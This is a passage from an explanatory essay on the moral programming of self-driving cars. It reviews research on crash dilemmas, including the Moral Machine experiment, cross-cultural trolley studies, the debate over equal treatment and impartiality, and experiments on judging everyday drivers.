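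Defenders of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree, treat intuitions somewhat like observations in science. An observation can be wrong, but many careful observations that contradict a theory are evidence against it. Suppose harm minimisation implies that a car must kill a child in the back seat to save two strangers. If people still find this appalling after thinking it over, that counts against harm minimisation, though they could also change their minds if the case for the theory is strong enough.

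Singer has long objected that this method can preserve prejudice, since a society could adjust its principles to fit whatever it already believes. Defenders answer that the method also requires people to consider rival theories and scientific evidence about where their intuitions come from. Greene's experiments then count as part of that evidence, and the dispute is mainly about how much weight to give an intuition that no one has yet explained away.

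Rawls wanted to begin with considered judgments, and would set aside those that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. That excludes the judgment of a passenger with five seconds to choose. The judgments of observers who have 30 seconds and no obvious stake in the answer are better evidence. In the experiments by Frank and colleagues, 42% of these observers would kill one pedestrian to save two adult passengers, and 57% would do so when one of the two passengers was a child. About half therefore rejected the choice that saved more lives, and neither haste nor self-interest easily explains this. They may have thought that pedestrians have a special claim to protection, which harm minimisation leaves out.

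### Permission to favour oneself and one's family

Some philosophers hold that morality allows people to put themselves and their families first. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought the man would have "one thought too many" if he stopped to work out whether impartial morality permits him to save his wife.

Samuel Scheffler proposed that people are morally permitted to give their own interests extra weight, up to some limit. In the brake-failure example, passengers could refuse to be sacrificed if they gave their own lives 1.25 times the weight of a pedestrian's, the same threshold as for the ethical knob. To refuse certain death when it would save ten people, a person would need to give their own life at least 10 times the weight of another's.

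We can roughly estimate the weights people use from the virtual reality experiment if we assume that the chasm would certainly have killed the driver and that a collision would have killed everyone in the group.

| What participants did | Share | Weight of their own life |
|---|---|---|
| Always sacrificed themselves | 39% | below 2 |
| Sacrificed themselves only for a large enough group | 17% | between 2 and 7 |
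| Always saved themselves | 20% | above 7 |

The other 24% followed no consistent pattern. These weights describe how people behaved, and a defender of partiality still has to say which are permissible.

If partiality is permissible, the people in the American surveys may not have contradicted themselves. Giving a kidney to a stranger is more moral than keeping it, but most people think nobody has a duty to give one and the law should not require it. Someone can think the same about a car that sacrifices its passenger. That would fit the fifth survey, in which participants gave the sacrifice a median of 70 out of 100 for morality but mostly did not want the law to enforce it.

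People could give the same answers out of self-interest or because they believe that passengers may refuse to be sacrificed, so these surveys cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by asking people who never travel by car. If those people also believed that passengers may refuse, self-interest could not be their reason.

One weakness of the comparison with kidneys is that a person who keeps both kidneys harms nobody, while a car that stays in its lane hits people. The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a similar objection to Scheffler, arguing that the extra weight Scheffler lets people give their own interests might permit them to kill a stranger for their own benefit. Scheffler's defenders can limit the permission to refusing sacrifices, so that it never covers harming others. It is unclear whether a passenger refuses a sacrifice or harms others when the brakes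 fail, because the passenger takes no action but chose to travel in the car that is about to hit the pedestrians.

Parents may favour their own children because of their relationship with them. A car manufacturer has no such relationship with its customers' children, so the parents' permission does not automatically extend to it. At most, the company could act on a parent's behalf.

Partiality gives even less support to people who want everyone else to ride in harm-minimising cars. Thomson changed her mind about the bystander at the switch after imagining that he could also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that if he would not die to save the five, he cannot decently make the lone workman die for them. Many participants in the American surveys similarly approved of other people's cars sacrificing their passengers but did not want their own cars to do the same. If they are entitled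 to refuse that sacrifice, so are other passengers, and a framework that makes it compulsory goes beyond what morality requires.

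## How far moral judgments about cars differ between cultures

Most of the experiments on self-sacrifice took place in the United States or Germany, and people elsewhere might object to different rules. The largest attempt to find out was the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The site began in English, and by March 2017 the team had added nine other languages.

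### What players saw

A player sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other. Each outcome kills one group of up to five characters and spares another, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. The twenty possible characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The scenarios assume that every death is certain and that the car identifies every kind of character correctly.

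A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 are divided equally among six factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In a gender dilemma, the software matches each female character with her male counterpart, such as a female doctor with a male doctor. In a dilemma about numbers, it puts the same characters on both sides and adds one to four more to one side.

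These dilemmas also vary at random in whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the choice is between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The combinations produce about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a player is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

### How to calculate an average effect

To separate the nine factors, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method that estimates the influence of several factors from a single set of choices. The result for each factor is its "average marginal component effect". For age, this is

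effect = share of younger groups that players spared − share of older groups that players spared

The other factors vary at random, so they tend to balance out. For example, younger groups cross illegally and ride in the car about as often as older ones. The software showed crossings without signals more often than crossings with them, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

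The effect of age was 0.49. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so players spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, which means players chose to stay on course 53% of the time and to swerve 47%.

The size of an effect depends partly on which groups the software pairs in its dilemmas. If half of the age dilemmas had paired two groups of the same age, players would have spared each age half the time in those dilemmas, whatever they chose. The overall share for younger groups would have fallen to about 62%, and the share for older groups would have risen to about 38%. The effect would have halved without any change in players' opinions. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas of this kind but left them out of the main results.

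Two other design choices limit what we can learn from the results about the brake-failure example. The researchers measured the preference for people who obey the law only in choices between two groups of pedestrians, one crossing legally and the other illegally. They measured the preference for pedestrians over passengers only at crossings without signals. Neither result shows how strongly people would protect pedestrians who ignored a signal when the alternative was to kill a passenger. Players did face such dilemmas, but we cannot work out the weight *w* for illegal crossing from the main results.

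### What players preferred

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also had a moderate preference for people who obeyed the law, and weaker ones for women over men, fit people over less fit people, and executives over homeless people. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course were weak.

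The influence of age is clearer in the results for individual characters. Players were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult man or woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs but more often than cats.

After a session, players could fill in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 did. None of these characteristics changed any preference by as much as 0.1. Both men and women preferred to spare female characters, but women did so more strongly. The researchers also compared contrasting groups, such as people who earned less than $10,000 a year and people who earned more than $80,000. Each of the nine average preferences had the same direction in every group.

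Individual players still disagreed a great deal, since about a quarter of decisions in age dilemmas spared the older group. But knowing a player's gender, income or religion would not have helped much in predicting their choices.

### Three groups of countries

The researchers used internet addresses to find out which country each player was in, then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine effects and put all nine on a common scale, so that a typical difference between countries counted equally for every factor. The distance between two countries was then

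distance = √(*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *d*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *d*<sub>9</sub>²)

where each *d* is the difference between them on one factor. A program started with every country in a group of its own. It repeatedly merged the two groups that could join with the smallest increase in variation inside groups. The resulting tree had three main branches.

| Group | Examples | How its preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
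| Western | North America and much of Europe | between the other two groups on age and social status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | weaker preferences for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and French overseas territories | stronger preferences for the young, people of higher status, women and the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

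A program of this kind will sort any list of countries into groups, whether or not real divisions exist between them. But these groups resemble those on a map of cultural values that political scientists had drawn from other surveys. The program placed Spain next to Portugal rather than with the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. The same groups appeared when the researchers included only players who relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so differences in language probably do not explain them.

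The groups are still very broad. A manufacturer that used one setting for each group would program its cars the same way for Japan and Pakistan. It would also give France the same setting as Argentina but a different one from Belgium.

### Strength and direction

Countries could differ in the direction of a preference, if one spared the young and another the old, or only in its strength, if both spared the young but one did so more often. Krügel's (2024) dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, concludes that the three groups of countries differ mainly in strength. Gender is the factor on which a few countries may differ in direction, because Awad and colleagues found a preference for sparing women in "nearly all" countries.

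The Moral Machine website scores countries on a scale from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the country with the strongest. This can make countries that share a preference, but differ in how strongly they hold it, appear to have opposite preferences. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores of four countries.

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
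|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that Japanese players had the weakest preference for saving more people among the 117 countries on the list. It does not mean that they did not care how many people died. The lowest and highest marks on the scale of the researchers' chart for this preference are 0.4 and 0.6. If those were the weakest and strongest effects in any country, a country at 0.4 would score 0, even though its players spared the larger group 70% of the time. A country at 0.6 would score 1, and its players would spare the larger group 80% of the time.

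With these figures, the gap between the two countries would be 10 percentage points, while 20% to 30% of the decisions within each country would go against the majority. A car that followed the national majority would therefore act against many more people's choices at home than the gap suggests. Some players who decided against the majority may have cared about numbers but cared more about another factor, such as who was crossing legally.

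Countries that share a preference will make the same choice when only that factor is at stake. If two countries both prefer to save the young, both will save a child rather than an elderly person. But countries that prefer to save both the young and the greater number can still disagree when these preferences conflict, because they may weigh them differently. Suppose a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. A country that gives a child 1.5 times the weight of an elderly person would save the two elderly people, while a country that gives a child 2.5 times the weight would save the child.

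### What national differences go along with

Awad and colleagues looked for features of a country that might predict its preferences. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the countries are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Feature of the country | Moral Machine result | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More individualistic culture | stronger preference for saving more people | 0.50 | 87 |
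| More individualistic culture | stronger preference for the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Stronger rule of law | stronger preference for people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Higher income per person | stronger preference for people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Greater economic inequality | stronger preference for people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Better health and survival of women relative to men | stronger preference for women | 0.29 | 104 |
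| Greater cultural distance from the United States | preferences less like American ones | 0.49 | 72 |

Individualistic cultures emphasise the distinct value of each person, which could explain why their members care more about how many people are saved. The weaker preference for saving the young in collectivist cultures could reflect their emphasis on respect for older people. The researchers suggest that people who see inequality every day may come to see it as normal, or that a society's belief in equality may influence both its economy and its moral judgments. They did not try to establish causes, but the results held when they controlled for several other differences between countries.

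All of these correlations are moderate or weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two rankings have in common. That share is 25% for individualism and saving more people, and only 9% for the rule of law and legal crossing. Most of the variation between countries must have other sources, including chance.

The preference for sparing people who cross legally was about equally strong in all three groups of countries, yet it was stronger in countries that were richer and had better institutions. Both can be true because each group contains rich and poor countries. On this question, Japan may have more in common with Germany than with Pakistan, even though the program grouped it with Pakistan. The most useful way to group countries therefore depends on the moral question.

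### Who played

The players had heard about a popular website and wanted to try it; they weren't chosen to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample may not match any country's population and tell policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". They argue that the players probably resemble the people who will use self-driving cars first. But these cars will also share the road with people who never go online, and who may be more likely to be pedestrians.

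Self-selection matters especially when comparing countries. If the site attracted a broad range of people in one country and mainly students in another, some of the apparent difference between the countries would really be a difference between students and everyone else. This is less worrying because age, income and education had little influence on people's judgments, and because the results match other evidence about culture. However, the researchers measured the influence of these traits only among people who chose to play and then to fill in a survey.

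The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each answered two age dilemmas, an effect of 0.49 based on their 202 decisions would have a margin of error of about 0.12, so the country's true effect could easily be anywhere between 0.37 and 0.61. Results from countries with so few respondents are too uncertain to use for setting a car's rules, even if the respondents were representative.

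Researchers also disagree about whether the game's forced choices, which never let players treat people equally, exaggerate players' preferences for some kinds of people over others.

### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The same website had a "classic" mode with trolleys instead of cars. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, at least 200 from each country, who had judged all three cases in this mode.

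| Case | What saves the five workers | Average share who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | turning the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker | 81% |
| Loop | turning it onto a track where one worker's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | pushing a large man in front of it | 51% |

In all 42 countries, people found sacrificing one person to save five most acceptable in the switch case, less so in the loop case, and least in the footbridge case. In the switch case, the one worker's death is a side effect, and the plan would work just as well if he were not there. In the loop case, the five survive only because the trolley hits him. The footbridge case adds physical force. People in every country seem to find it worse to use someone's death as a means, and even worse to push him.

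The researchers thought that basic features of human psychology explained this order better than local norms. Jiang and Harvey (2025) point out in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* that the researchers offered no evidence for this. Societies could also have developed similar norms because they faced similar problems.

Countries agreed less about how acceptable each sacrifice was. The gap between the loop and footbridge cases varied even among countries with large samples, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation. People in Eastern countries were generally less willing than people in Western countries to sacrifice one person, but there were large differences within Asia. Americans were among the most willing in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese were among the least willing in the East. Earlier studies that compared the United States with China or Japan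 may therefore have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

The best predictor the researchers examined was relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, people tend to keep the same friends and associates for life and have few chances to replace them, so they have more to lose by offending anyone. Other experiments in Western countries had found that people place less trust in someone who would sacrifice one life to save several. The researchers therefore expected fewer people to support the sacrifice in societies with low relational mobility.

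The data fitted this prediction. The correlation between relational mobility and willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 in the switch case, 0.56 in the loop case and 0.64 in the footbridge case. These correlations remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, income and religiosity. Within Asia the correlations were even higher, from 0.83 to 0.95, but the sample included so few Asian countries that the true figure for the loop case could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98.

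If this explanation is correct, it is unclear whether the national differences reflect different moral beliefs. People who worry about losing their friends might come to find the sacrifice unthinkable, or they might only hide their real opinion. The explanation also may not apply to cars, because someone who says that a car should swerve is not offering to kill anybody personally.

The 42-country study has much the same weakness as the Moral Machine experiment because it relied on visitors to the same website. The researchers estimate that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

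### Comparisons with China

Smaller studies give researchers more control over who takes part. Jiang and Harvey gave versions of the switch and footbridge trolley cases to 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. The trolley would kill people in half of the cases and injure them severely, but without lasting effects, in the other half. Participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice acceptable, then rated how likely they would be to carry it out themselves.

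The English and Chinese participants' responses had a lot in common. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone. Whether people would die or only be injured made no significant difference to either group. Both also expected other people to find the sacrifice more acceptable than their own willingness to act suggested.

The Chinese participants gave slightly lower ratings overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some more specific differences were statistically significant. The two groups made similar estimates of what other people would accept, but the Chinese participants were less likely to say that they would act. They were also more reluctant than the English participants to flip the switch, though not to push the man. Whether the action was flipping a switch or pushing someone explained about 7% of the variation in answers, while each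 of these cultural differences explained less than half a percent.

Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove of them, but they call this speculative. The Chinese group was also younger, with an average age of 27 compared with 40 in the English group, and included more women and more graduates. An earlier study they cite found a much larger gap, although most people in both groups were willing to flip the switch (81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese people).

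Only one of these comparisons with China asked about cars. In *Regional differences in public perceptions of autonomous vehicles facing moral dilemmas*, Kim and Wang (2024) presented 1,500 adults in the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China with a scenario in which a car could save either its passenger or a pedestrian. Either the driver or the car made the decision, depending on the version. Participants rated how ethical the decision was and how safe and intelligent the car seemed, and said whether they would buy one.

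These ratings did not differ significantly by whether the decision protected the passenger or the pedestrian, or by who had made it. They did differ by the region where participants lived, and differences in collectivism may explain part of this. But people in one region may also have a better opinion of self-driving cars, or give more generous ratings, than people in another, so a difference in overall ratings does not show that the regions disagree about whom the car should save. Still, it shows that a company could face different levels of resistance in Hong Kong and in mainland China even if its cars followed the same rule in both.

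### Agreement about everyday risk

All of these studies were about situations in which someone was certain to be killed or hurt. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) instead compared views about ordinary traffic among almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. They asked participants to position a yellow self-driving car between other road users, as in their earlier German survey.

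The answers were very similar across all eight countries. When choosing the car's position, the vast majority of participants considered how severe a collision would be as well as how likely it was, and the balance they struck on average hardly differed between countries. No country's participants protected themselves at others' expense the way people do when they choose a car for crash dilemmas, and none gave cyclists more space than their greater vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the world could agree more easily on how cars should manage risk than on how they should crash.

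This is the best evidence so far that one set of rules for everyday driving could be acceptable in very different societies. But the German survey in Krügel and Uhl's (2024) *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* suggests that people make only small adjustments in this task. With one person on each side, participants put the car almost exactly in the middle. With five people on one side and one on the other, the trend across all the scenes suggests that they moved an empty car only about 9 of the 99 steps further from the five. If people in other countries also stayed close to the middle, national differences would have had little room to appear.

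### What could reconcile the findings

The results may differ partly because the studies tested different judgments. In the Moral Machine, groups of countries differed most clearly over age, social status, gender and pets, none of which seems to have played a role in the risk study. People in two countries could disagree about whether a child matters more than an elderly person and still agree about how much room to give a car with five people in it.

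This cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies covered the number of people at risk. In the Moral Machine experiment, the preference for saving more people was stronger in individualistic countries, but the results of the risk study hardly differed between countries.

The way people answered may account for some of this. In the brake-failure example, the imaginary societies A and B wanted opposite actions because they gave people who cross illegally weights of 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose that a car in each society now has to pass between a person crossing illegally and a person crossing legally, and that the chance of hitting either doubles for every 20 centimetres the car moves towards them. The lowest weighted risk is then at

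distance from the middle = 10 cm × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*)

The car in society A should drive about 5.1 centimetres closer to the person crossing illegally, and the car in society B about 1.5 centimetres closer. The values that led to opposite decisions in a crash now lead to positions less than 4 centimetres apart, so the two societies would appear to agree in a survey.

However, they would not agree completely. People who cross illegally would be about 13% more likely to be hit in society A than in society B, which could mean many more deaths over billions of journeys. So even if national averages "hardly differ", some countries might not be satisfied with the same settings as others.

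Krügel notes that many philosophers suspect moral judgments change when outcomes are uncertain. In ordinary traffic, nobody has to choose a victim, and everyone will probably get home safely. If people in some societies reject sacrifices because they fear seeming untrustworthy, that fear should matter less when they are only moving a car a few centimetres.

A reluctance to intervene could have a similar effect. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a model in which answers to moral dilemmas depend on concern for consequences (*C*), concern for moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for doing nothing (*I*). In an ordinary trolley case, where a norm forbids the action that would save more people, the probability that someone chooses to act is

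*C* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *N*) × (1 − *I*)

If *C* is 0.4 and *N* is 0.3 in two countries, but *I* is 0.4 in the first and 0.7 in the second, about 65% of people in the first country would flip the switch, compared with 53% in the second. A researcher might conclude that people in the second country care less about saving lives, when the only difference is that they have a stronger preference for doing nothing.

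The 42-country study and the English and Chinese experiments cannot rule out a preference for inaction as the explanation, because saving more people always required action. The Moral Machine avoided this problem by randomly varying which group the car would hit if it stayed on course. In the German risk survey, the car started in a random position and always drove somewhere between the other two vehicles, so participants had no obvious way to do nothing. A preference for inaction might therefore explain why countries differ over trolleys and agree about everyday driving, but it explains the Moral Machine's results less convincingly.

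Finally, Krügel and Uhl's eight countries offer less variety than 130. They chose countries with different cultural backgrounds but may have missed some of the societies that differ most.

### A study that could decide

To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of task. They would need representative samples from perhaps twenty countries, including several in Asia, so that the result did not depend on comparing the United States with China or Japan. Each participant would judge some crashes in which death was certain, some in which it was only likely, and some everyday manoeuvres with a tiny risk. The number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally would vary in the same way in all three.

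The study would also have to vary whether the car must swerve to save more people, and let participants say that the car should treat everyone equally. Translators would check each version by translating it back into the original language, as Jiang and Harvey did. The translations matter because people are more likely to favour sacrificing one person to save several when they answer in a foreign language.

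The researchers could then convert every answer into a weight, such as how many elderly people participants consider equivalent to one child, and so compare a choice between two deaths with a movement of a few centimetres. If uncertainty makes countries agree more, the differences between their weights should shrink as the risk falls. If the earlier studies reached different results because they asked about different factors, countries should still disagree about age when the risk is tiny, and should agree about the number of people even when death is certain. If the views of the volunteers who played the Moral Machine were unrepresentative of their countries, many of the differences should disappear in the representative samples, even for crashes that are certain to kill someone.

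## Whether surveys show what people want cars to do

Even a representative sample can give misleading results if a survey leaves out the answer most people would have chosen. The Moral Machine did not offer equal treatment as an option, so a player who thought cars should ignore gender still had to send the car towards either the man or the woman. The reliability of such answers matters to relativists and supporters of voting, who need to know what the public believes.

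### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran a simplified version of the experiment with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They asked eight questions about how to program cars, one for each Moral Machine factor except species. About half the participants, selected at random, had to say which of two groups the car should save. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

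When participants had to choose, 87.7% wanted cars to save women over men. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Participants were randomly assigned to one version of the question, so the two groups should have held similar views. At least about 85% of people, then, would save women if they had to choose but would rather treat both equally. The forced choices also closely matched the Moral Machine's results, so a difference between the two studies' samples cannot explain the change. Equal treatment, when offered, was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people.

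The third option might have been popular only because it did not mention killing. In a second study, 843 Americans therefore read a version stating that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, since 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Participants may have thought that people who choose to break a rule are partly responsible for the danger, while being old or male does not make anyone responsible for it.

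A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only structural features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk and whether the car must swerve. The other also considered personal features, such as age. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. This figure probably overstates the opposition to using age, because neither car suited someone who wanted cars to spare children but not to favour the rich. In the second study, only 61.1% wanted cars to ignore age.

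Bigman and Gray also imagined a survey that forced people to choose between killing black people and killing white people. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want to share the road with racist cars. The same could be true of answers about gender and status.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had made equality attractive. In the first study, one option was to kill children and another was to kill elderly people, while the third was to treat their lives equally. They suggested that an equally valid third option would have been to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. They also noted that the less attractive wording in the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (Some of this drop may have another cause, because the second study used a different online panel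 and included only Americans.)

They added that players who objected to using age could have ignored it. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. But ignoring age would have been demanding, because someone choosing between a girl and an elderly woman would have had to think of a rule that leaves age out, such as always staying on course, and apply it throughout the game.

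The reply also presented unpublished data that avoided the wording problem. After the 13 dilemmas, players could open a page with a slider for each of the nine factors. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players who wanted equal treatment could set it to the unlabeled middle. Of the players who saw the page, 585,531 (more than 99%) moved at least one slider.

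Players' slider settings confirmed strong preferences for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people who cross legally over people who do not. For gender and fitness, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equality. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status, where players had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment with the slider. Awad and colleagues concluded that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that players would not want cars to act on.

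Each slider started at the software's estimate of the player's preference, based on their earlier choices, so a player who left it there may have agreed with the estimate or not bothered to change it. When the researchers looked only at players who had moved the slider in question, they found the same pattern. But players who had just chosen to save several children may still have been reluctant to contradict that choice when they set the slider.

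The two sides agree about more than their exchange might suggest.

| Factor | Most common slider setting | Bigman and Gray's second study |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | equality | 92.6% would ignore it |
| Fitness | equality | 88.8% would ignore it |
| Social status | equality | 84.7% would ignore it |
| Age | favours the young | 61.1% would ignore it |
| Lawfulness | favours people who cross legally | 53.1% would spare the law-abiding |

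Bigman and Gray showed that forced choice can make people appear to want discrimination that most of them would reject. Awad and colleagues showed that support for equality depends on how a survey describes it, and that many people favour the young even when they could choose equality. Neither side showed what people would think after hearing the arguments. We also don't know whether the preference for equality is as strong in other cultures, because Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries and the published slider results combine players from around the world.

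Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between judging a case and choosing a rule. Moral Machine players decide what one car should do in one crash, while Bigman and Gray asked how to program all cars. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) questions the assumption that we can design machines by considering the choices individual drivers used to face. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, even a very slight preference for saving the woman is enough to decide. A rule that applied this preference to every car would give all men less protection than all women, so someone could save the woman in the single case and still reject the rule.

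### What equal treatment would require

If a car must hit one of two people, an instruction to treat them equally does not specify which one. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that people's preference is better described as impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal features have no influence on the decision. Impartiality determines only what the car must ignore, so the car also needs a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next.

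The choice of rule can affect how many people die. Suppose that a car will kill a mother and her child if it goes straight, but can save the mother by swerving left or the child by swerving right. Staying on course is impartial but kills both of them. It would be better, and still impartial, to rule out going straight, because that kills one more person than swerving, and then choose at random between left and right.

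Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about crashes with one victim on each side. Each person answered nine questions, which combined three pairs of victims with the three decision rules. Participants chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time for a man and a woman, 73.5% for a doctor and a homeless person, but 41.2% for a child and an elderly person. Staying on course was the most popular rule, at 76.1%, followed by random choice at 67.0% and alternating at 61.1%.

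Most answers about age therefore favoured the child, although Bigman's two earlier studies had found majorities for ignoring age. The sample was small, but a fall from 77.3% in the first of those studies to 41.2% is too large to be chance alone. People may like equality in the abstract but change their minds when they see that it means letting a child die because the child happened to be in the car's path.

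People may have supported random choice because one person would die either way, so tossing a coin wouldn't increase the number of deaths. In an earlier experiment, hardly anyone would toss a coin when they could save either one person or five.

These results help little with the brake-failure example, where nobody's age or gender is known. Even if everyone wanted cars to be impartial, as the German ban on weighing lives by personal features requires, they could still disagree about whether the car should stay in its lane or swerve.

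### Judging ordinary drivers

All of these surveys asked about crashes in which somebody dies, and people may use different standards for everyday driving. Researchers at North Carolina State University study such judgments with the Agent-Deed-Consequences model. According to the model, people judge an action by the person's character and intentions (the agent), whether the action follows the rules (the deed), and how things turn out (the consequences). These parts correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Judgments are easy when all three parts are good or all three are bad. They are harder when the parts are mixed, as when a drug dealer drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital and the child dies anyway.

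In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a parent who is late taking a child to school approaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. Each participant read one of the eight versions and rated what the parent did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

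All three parts of the model affected the ratings. The table gives the averages for the parent's character and driving.

| | Speeds up | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

An abusive parent who stopped at the light received almost the same rating as a caring parent who did not. Stopping raised the caring parent's rating by 3.2 points but the abusive parent's by only 1.8. A second story, about a man taking a cat to an animal hospital, produced no clear results, and the researchers left it out of their later analysis.

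The researchers expected utilitarians to care more about outcomes and deontologists more about rules, but found no such difference. Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, says in NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?* that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" and that the findings can therefore be generalised.

The study does not support such a strong claim. Failing to find a difference between groups does not show that their members agree, and answers varied more within the groups than between them. The groups also matched the schools of thought poorly. Only 37 participants were classed as deontologists. The 159 classed as virtue ethicists agreed more strongly with the utilitarian statements than the utilitarians did, and with the deontological statements than the deontologists did.

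### The same story in text and video

*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 457 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. This time the three schools were about equally large, and the researchers again found no sign that a person's preferred theory changed how much each part of the model mattered. This is better evidence that ethicists with different theories judge everyday driving in similar ways.

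However, the format of the stories made a large difference. About half of the ethicists read slightly adapted versions of the two earlier stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated videos. The table shows how many points each part of the model added to the average rating when it was good instead of bad.

| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's character | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Following the traffic rule | −1.4 | +1.7 |
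| Avoiding a collision | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Readers thought it more acceptable to break the traffic rule than to follow it, while viewers thought the opposite. Avoiding a collision mattered most to readers but had no significant effect on viewers' judgments. The videos opened with striking scenes showing the driver's character, such as cruelty to a stray dog, which may have distracted viewers from a minor accident.

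Cecchini and colleagues do not have a compelling explanation for why the readers preferred breaking the rule. They suggest that readers may have regarded offences such as passing a stop sign as trivial. But the philosophers in the earlier study read nearly the same text and preferred drivers who followed the rules.

In a second experiment, 146 students watched 15 videos on screens that surrounded them. The driver's character changed the students' ratings by about 3 points, while following the rules and avoiding a collision each added a little under 1 point. The researchers conclude that the two experiments partially support their model.

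Both tests of the model concerned human drivers, so the results are hard to apply to self-driving cars. The driver's character had the most consistent influence, but a car cannot be a caring or abusive parent. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's driving style, such as how it brakes or whether it is courteous at junctions, could play a similar role.

In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked students to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant various moral factors were to what a self-driving car should do. They showed 103 students black-and-white drawings of traffic scenes and 101 students colour animations of the same scenes. In a dangerous scene, the pedestrian's own responsibility for the danger averaged 3.12 among students who saw the drawing and 3.55 among those who saw the animation. In a harmless scene, protecting the car from damage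 averaged 3.81 with the drawing and about 3.1 with the animation.

Gros and colleagues concluded that animation makes people more utilitarian, because it increased their concern about physical harm and vulnerability. But it also increased ratings for the pedestrian's responsibility and for social status, which are not obviously utilitarian concerns. Animation also seems to have made safe situations look dangerous. Students who saw drawings recognised the harmless scenes 60% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw animations.

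The effects were mostly small, and the two groups took part about a year apart. The animations also added colour, movement and depth together, so we cannot tell which mattered. Still, an animated version of the brake-failure example might lead people to blame the pedestrians more, and so make them more inclined to keep the car in its lane.

### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

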